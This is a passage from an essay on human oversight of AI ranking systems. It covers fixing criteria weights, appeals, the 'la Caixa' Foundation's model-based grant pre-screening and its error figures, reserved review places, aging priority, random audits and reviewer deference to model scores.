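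It is important to separate control of the criteria's weights from control of the scores, because someone who controls both can put almost any finding first and give a respectable reason for it. The panel should therefore fix the weights before it sees this month's findings. This is harder when people learn what they want only by looking at examples, as they often do (a problem known as criteria drift), but the panel can practise on old findings before committing to the weights.

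Fixed dates are a problem in an emergency. If attackers start using a new kind of flaw, the staff should be able to change the rules the same day. The change could lapse after 30 days unless the panel confirms it. The staff should make these changes openly so that others can contest them, as Heidari and Mohseni ask for any override.

Publishing reasons is also risky when the findings are security flaws, because a detailed explanation would help attackers. A team can publish its criteria, weights and totals immediately and withhold the reasons for each decision until a fix is released.

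A deeper weakness of appeals is that they only work for people who know a decision was made. A scientist is told when a proposal is turned down, but a patient whose clinic runs flawed software doesn't know that the flaw exists, let alone that a model ranked it 700th. For findings like that, a team has to check its own rankings for mistakes.

### The "la Caixa" Foundation's screening of proposals

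The best-documented case is the "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity that receives 500 to 700 applications a year for its main biomedical programme and funds about one in twenty. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues describe in *AI-assisted pre-screening of biomedical research proposals* how the foundation came to use models to remove weak proposals before expert review.

Three small language models, trained on past proposals and their reviewers' scores, each use the full text of a new proposal to sort it into one of three classes. In 2023 the bottom class corresponded to a score below 5.54 out of 8. The system flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. Two people who have served on the programme's selection committees then look at it, and if either has a reasonable doubt, it still goes to expert review. The models get no personal details about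 the applicants.

In 2022 the foundation ran the system in the background while every proposal went through the normal process, so it could see what happened to the ones the system would have rejected. The system went live in 2023. The figures for 2025 come from Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*.

| Round | Proposals | Flagged by all three models | Rescued by people | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
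| 2022 (trial only) | 546 | 116 | 30 (26%) | 86 |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 (36%) | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 (38%) | 76 |

The models did well in the trial. About 80 proposals usually reach the interview stage, so 116 picked at random from the 546 would have included about 17 of them. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report that only one flagged proposal got that far. Since the models were trained on reviewers' scores, this shows that they can predict what reviewers will reject, which isn't quite the same as identifying bad research.

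The human check did worse. None of the 30 proposals that people rescued from removal reached an interview. Both people had agreed to remove the only flagged proposal that reached an interview, and it won funding.

The foundation had also given the same reviewers 13 proposals that no model had flagged. They would have removed one of those too, and it also won funding. That mistake is hard to attribute to the algorithm, although the reviewers knew that most of the batch had been flagged. Both projects looked unlike the ones that usually succeed in the programme, so it is more likely that the reviewers and the models were both biased toward familiar proposals.

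Since the trial, nobody has been able to find out how often fundable proposals are removed, because removed proposals get no expert review. In the trial, one of the 86 removed proposals was fundable. At that rate, the 76 removed in 2025 would have included about one, but with only a single case to go on, the true number could be anywhere from almost none to about five.

The savings are modest. If each proposal gets three expert reviews, removing 76 proposals avoids 228 reviews but requires 244 quick readings, two for each of the 122 flagged proposals. Several reviewers doubted that this was worth the trouble and suggested a lottery among proposals that pass the first screen. The foundation refused, partly because about 30% of the proposals that reach expert review are still immature.

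The system has a mixed record on Daniels and Sabin's conditions. The "la Caixa" Foundation has been unusually open about its methods and mistakes. But the models have no criteria and only detect statistical similarity to low-scoring proposals, so their output can't provide an applicant with a relevant reason. Expert reviewers in a separate health programme, by contrast, use the foundation's published weights of 60% for the science and methods, 20% for need and 20% for feasibility. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues name the lack of any way to contest a removal as their major concern.

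Enforcement is also limited. European data-protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, but it includes no test of whether the person involved is competent. Foundation staff and the firms that supplied the system wrote the main account of it. *Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025), a handbook from an institute that the foundation helps to fund, contains another case study.

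The foundation has kept the system. Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz (2025) said in *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment* that the foundation planned to make the algorithm's results easier to explain and to give the public access to the algorithm. According to the listings site fundsforNGOs, an algorithm and two human evaluators still checked content together in the 2026 round. The "la Caixa" Foundation's *2027 Call* (2026) keeps the content check, though it's unclear from the summary whether an algorithm takes part. The call also bars the leader of a proposal rejected at that stage from leading one in the next round. A wrong rejection can therefore shut a scientist out of leading a proposal for two rounds, which strengthens the case for an appeal.

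Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect yearly retraining to include removed proposals as examples of the bottom class, although no expert has scored them. If two people wrongly confirm a removal after a quick look, the next version of the models learns to repeat the mistake.

A stricter filter can do far more damage. In *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of screening 959 proposals to an Indian government programme. Of the 323 that a committee had passed on to expert review, a language model would have rejected 175 and a simple keyword method 68. The comparison somewhat favoured the keyword method, because people had chosen the keywords to suit the programme's priorities, and extra rules made the language model more likely to exclude proposals. But Nagarajappa and colleagues are right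 to measure how many good proposals a filter rejects, because later reviewers never see those, while they can still remove weak ones that get through. The language model rejected three-quarters of all the proposals, whereas the models at "la Caixa" flag about a fifth, and people then reinstate some of those.

### Reserved places, rising priority and random review

Three safeguards can protect findings that a scoring system undervalues, but each uses reviews that would otherwise go to higher-scoring findings.

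The simplest option is to reserve some review capacity for findings about slow harms, so that a rush of urgent findings can't increase their wait without limit, as happens in the queue example. Suppose a team can review 100 findings a week and reserves 20 places. It gives up what it would have learned from the findings ranked 81st to 100th by score. Someone also has to decide what counts as a slow harm, and people will soon learn to describe their findings that way to get them reviewed. In a week without 20 worthwhile candidates, the spare places should go back to the main list.

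Another option is to raise a finding's priority as it waits. Computer operating systems do this so that minor jobs eventually run. The rule could be

priority = score + a × weeks waited,

where a is the number of points that a finding gains each week. With a at 2, a finding that scored 40 overtakes a new one that scored 70 after just over 15 weeks.

Raising a finding's score the longer it waits works well in a queue that is only sometimes overloaded, but badly in a permanent backlog. Suppose 1,000 findings arrive each week with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, the team reviews 100, and each waiting finding gains one point a week. At first the team reviews everything that scores above 90. But as the scores of older findings rise, the score needed to get a review rises too, by about half a point a week. After about 20 weeks it reaches 100, and even a new finding with a perfect score has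 to wait. A team with a backlog like Glasswing's should cap the bonus at a few points, or apply it only within the reserved places.

Random review does a different job, because it measures how many important findings the ranking misses. Suppose the team with 1,000 arrivals and 100 reviews a week divides its reviews like this:

| How the team chooses | Reviews per week |
|---|---|
| Highest scores | 60 |
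| Reserved for slow harms | 20 |
| Drawn at random from the other 920 | 20 |

After three weeks the team has reviewed 60 random findings and decided that 3 should have been promoted, meaning they deserved a review more than the weakest findings chosen by score. That is 5%, which would be 46 of the 920 findings each week.

Three cases give only a rough estimate. The exact 95% interval for 3 out of 60 runs from about 1.0% to 13.9%, which is roughly 10 to 128 findings a week. The ranking is working well if the true figure is at the low end, but at the high end it misses more important findings each week than the team can review. If the rate stayed at 5% for 30 weeks, the team would have 30 cases out of 600, and the interval would narrow to about 31 to 65 findings a week. Even if the first 60 had included no cases, the true figure could still be as high as about 55 a week.

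The team has to do 20 reviews a week, which turn up, on average, one finding worth promoting. That is an inefficient way to find important things, but the team has no easier way to learn about the other 45 or so. Once it knows about them, it can look for what they have in common and fix the criteria. The foundation could do the same by sending ten of its removed proposals to expert review each year. That would take about 30 reviews and preserve most of the savings.

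The audit can't catch errors that the reviewers share with the model. If both think that software used by a few clinics is unimportant, the reviewer will agree with the low rank of a flaw in it and record the ranking as correct. If reviewers recognise only half of the findings that deserve promotion, the true number is about 92 a week, and no one could tell from the sample. The two unusual projects in the "la Caixa" trial came to light only because a separate selection committee later chose to fund them. A triage team can have people with a different stake, such as clinic staff, judge part of the random sample. It can also check what happened to a few rejected findings years later and use those outcomes as known answers.

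### Slow, expensive and open to capture

Funding applications are increasing faster than the number of people available to read them. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that 12 funders received 57% more applications on average in 2025 than in 2022. Even so, most funders in a discussion group run by DORA, which campaigns for better research assessment, prohibit using AI for scientific triage, a rule that gets harder to keep each year as applications increase.

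Human control is slow mainly when people score the findings themselves. A panel that meets four times a year to approve weights doesn't delay individual findings, because the model keeps scoring under the existing rules. The panel can delay the correction of a bad rule, but temporary emergency changes avoid most of that delay.

A stronger objection is that the safeguards take up too many reviews. In the worked example, they take 40 of the 100 available each week. A team could reasonably start with 20 random reviews a week, drop to five once the estimate has settled, and increase the number again whenever the model or the criteria change.

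Capture, where a group with something to gain takes control of the panel, is harder to prevent. A software company can send someone to every meeting, which a village clinic doesn't have the staff to do. Heidari and Mohseni accept that narrow interests can capture human judgement. Rotating the members, choosing some of them by lot and publishing how each one voted would help. Letting a model set the weights wouldn't remove the problem, because an interested party could then influence whoever trains the model or writes its prompt, and fewer people would be able to notice.

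### Do reviewers simply agree with the model?

All of this assumes people will overrule a model when it is wrong. Data & Society's *Response to the American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP) Request for Information* (2025) warns that scientists may defer too readily to outputs that look plausible, and experiments from the same year suggest the worry is justified.

Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates, with or without advice from a simulated AI. People who had no advice, or advice with no racial preference, picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), 44 doctors who had all taken a course on using AI diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. Doctors whose advice included deliberate errors scored 73% on average, compared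 with 85% for the others. Neither experiment was about ranking discoveries, and people may take more care when a real decision depends on them. But the errors lowered the doctors' scores despite their medical expertise and training in AI.

In 2025, people at the "la Caixa" Foundation overturned 38% of the models' flags, so they weren't approving everything. But the rate doesn't show that they overturned the right ones, and in the trial they hadn't. Reviewers there told the foundation that knowing an algorithm had already rejected a proposal might prejudice them. They discussed withholding that information, but the foundation decided against it because reviewers who didn't know which proposals were under suspicion would have to read them as thoroughly as any others, and the screening would save no work. The foundation relies instead on telling reviewers that wrongly removing a proposal does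 much more harm than reviewing one unnecessarily.

Random review doesn't face that trade-off, since its purpose is a careful second opinion. The team can mix the 20 random findings with the other 80 and hide every score until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. If reviewers knew which findings the system had rejected, they would tend to confirm the rejections, and the estimate of 46 missed findings would come out too low.

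A team can also measure how much reviewers defer to the model. For part of each week's reviews, it could show the model's score before the reviewer decides, and in a few of those cases raise or lower the score at random. If verdicts follow the altered scores, the reviewers are adding little judgment of their own. The team would have to warn reviewers that scores are sometimes altered, and have someone else judge the findings with altered scores again without seeing a score, so that no real flaw stays rejected because of the test.
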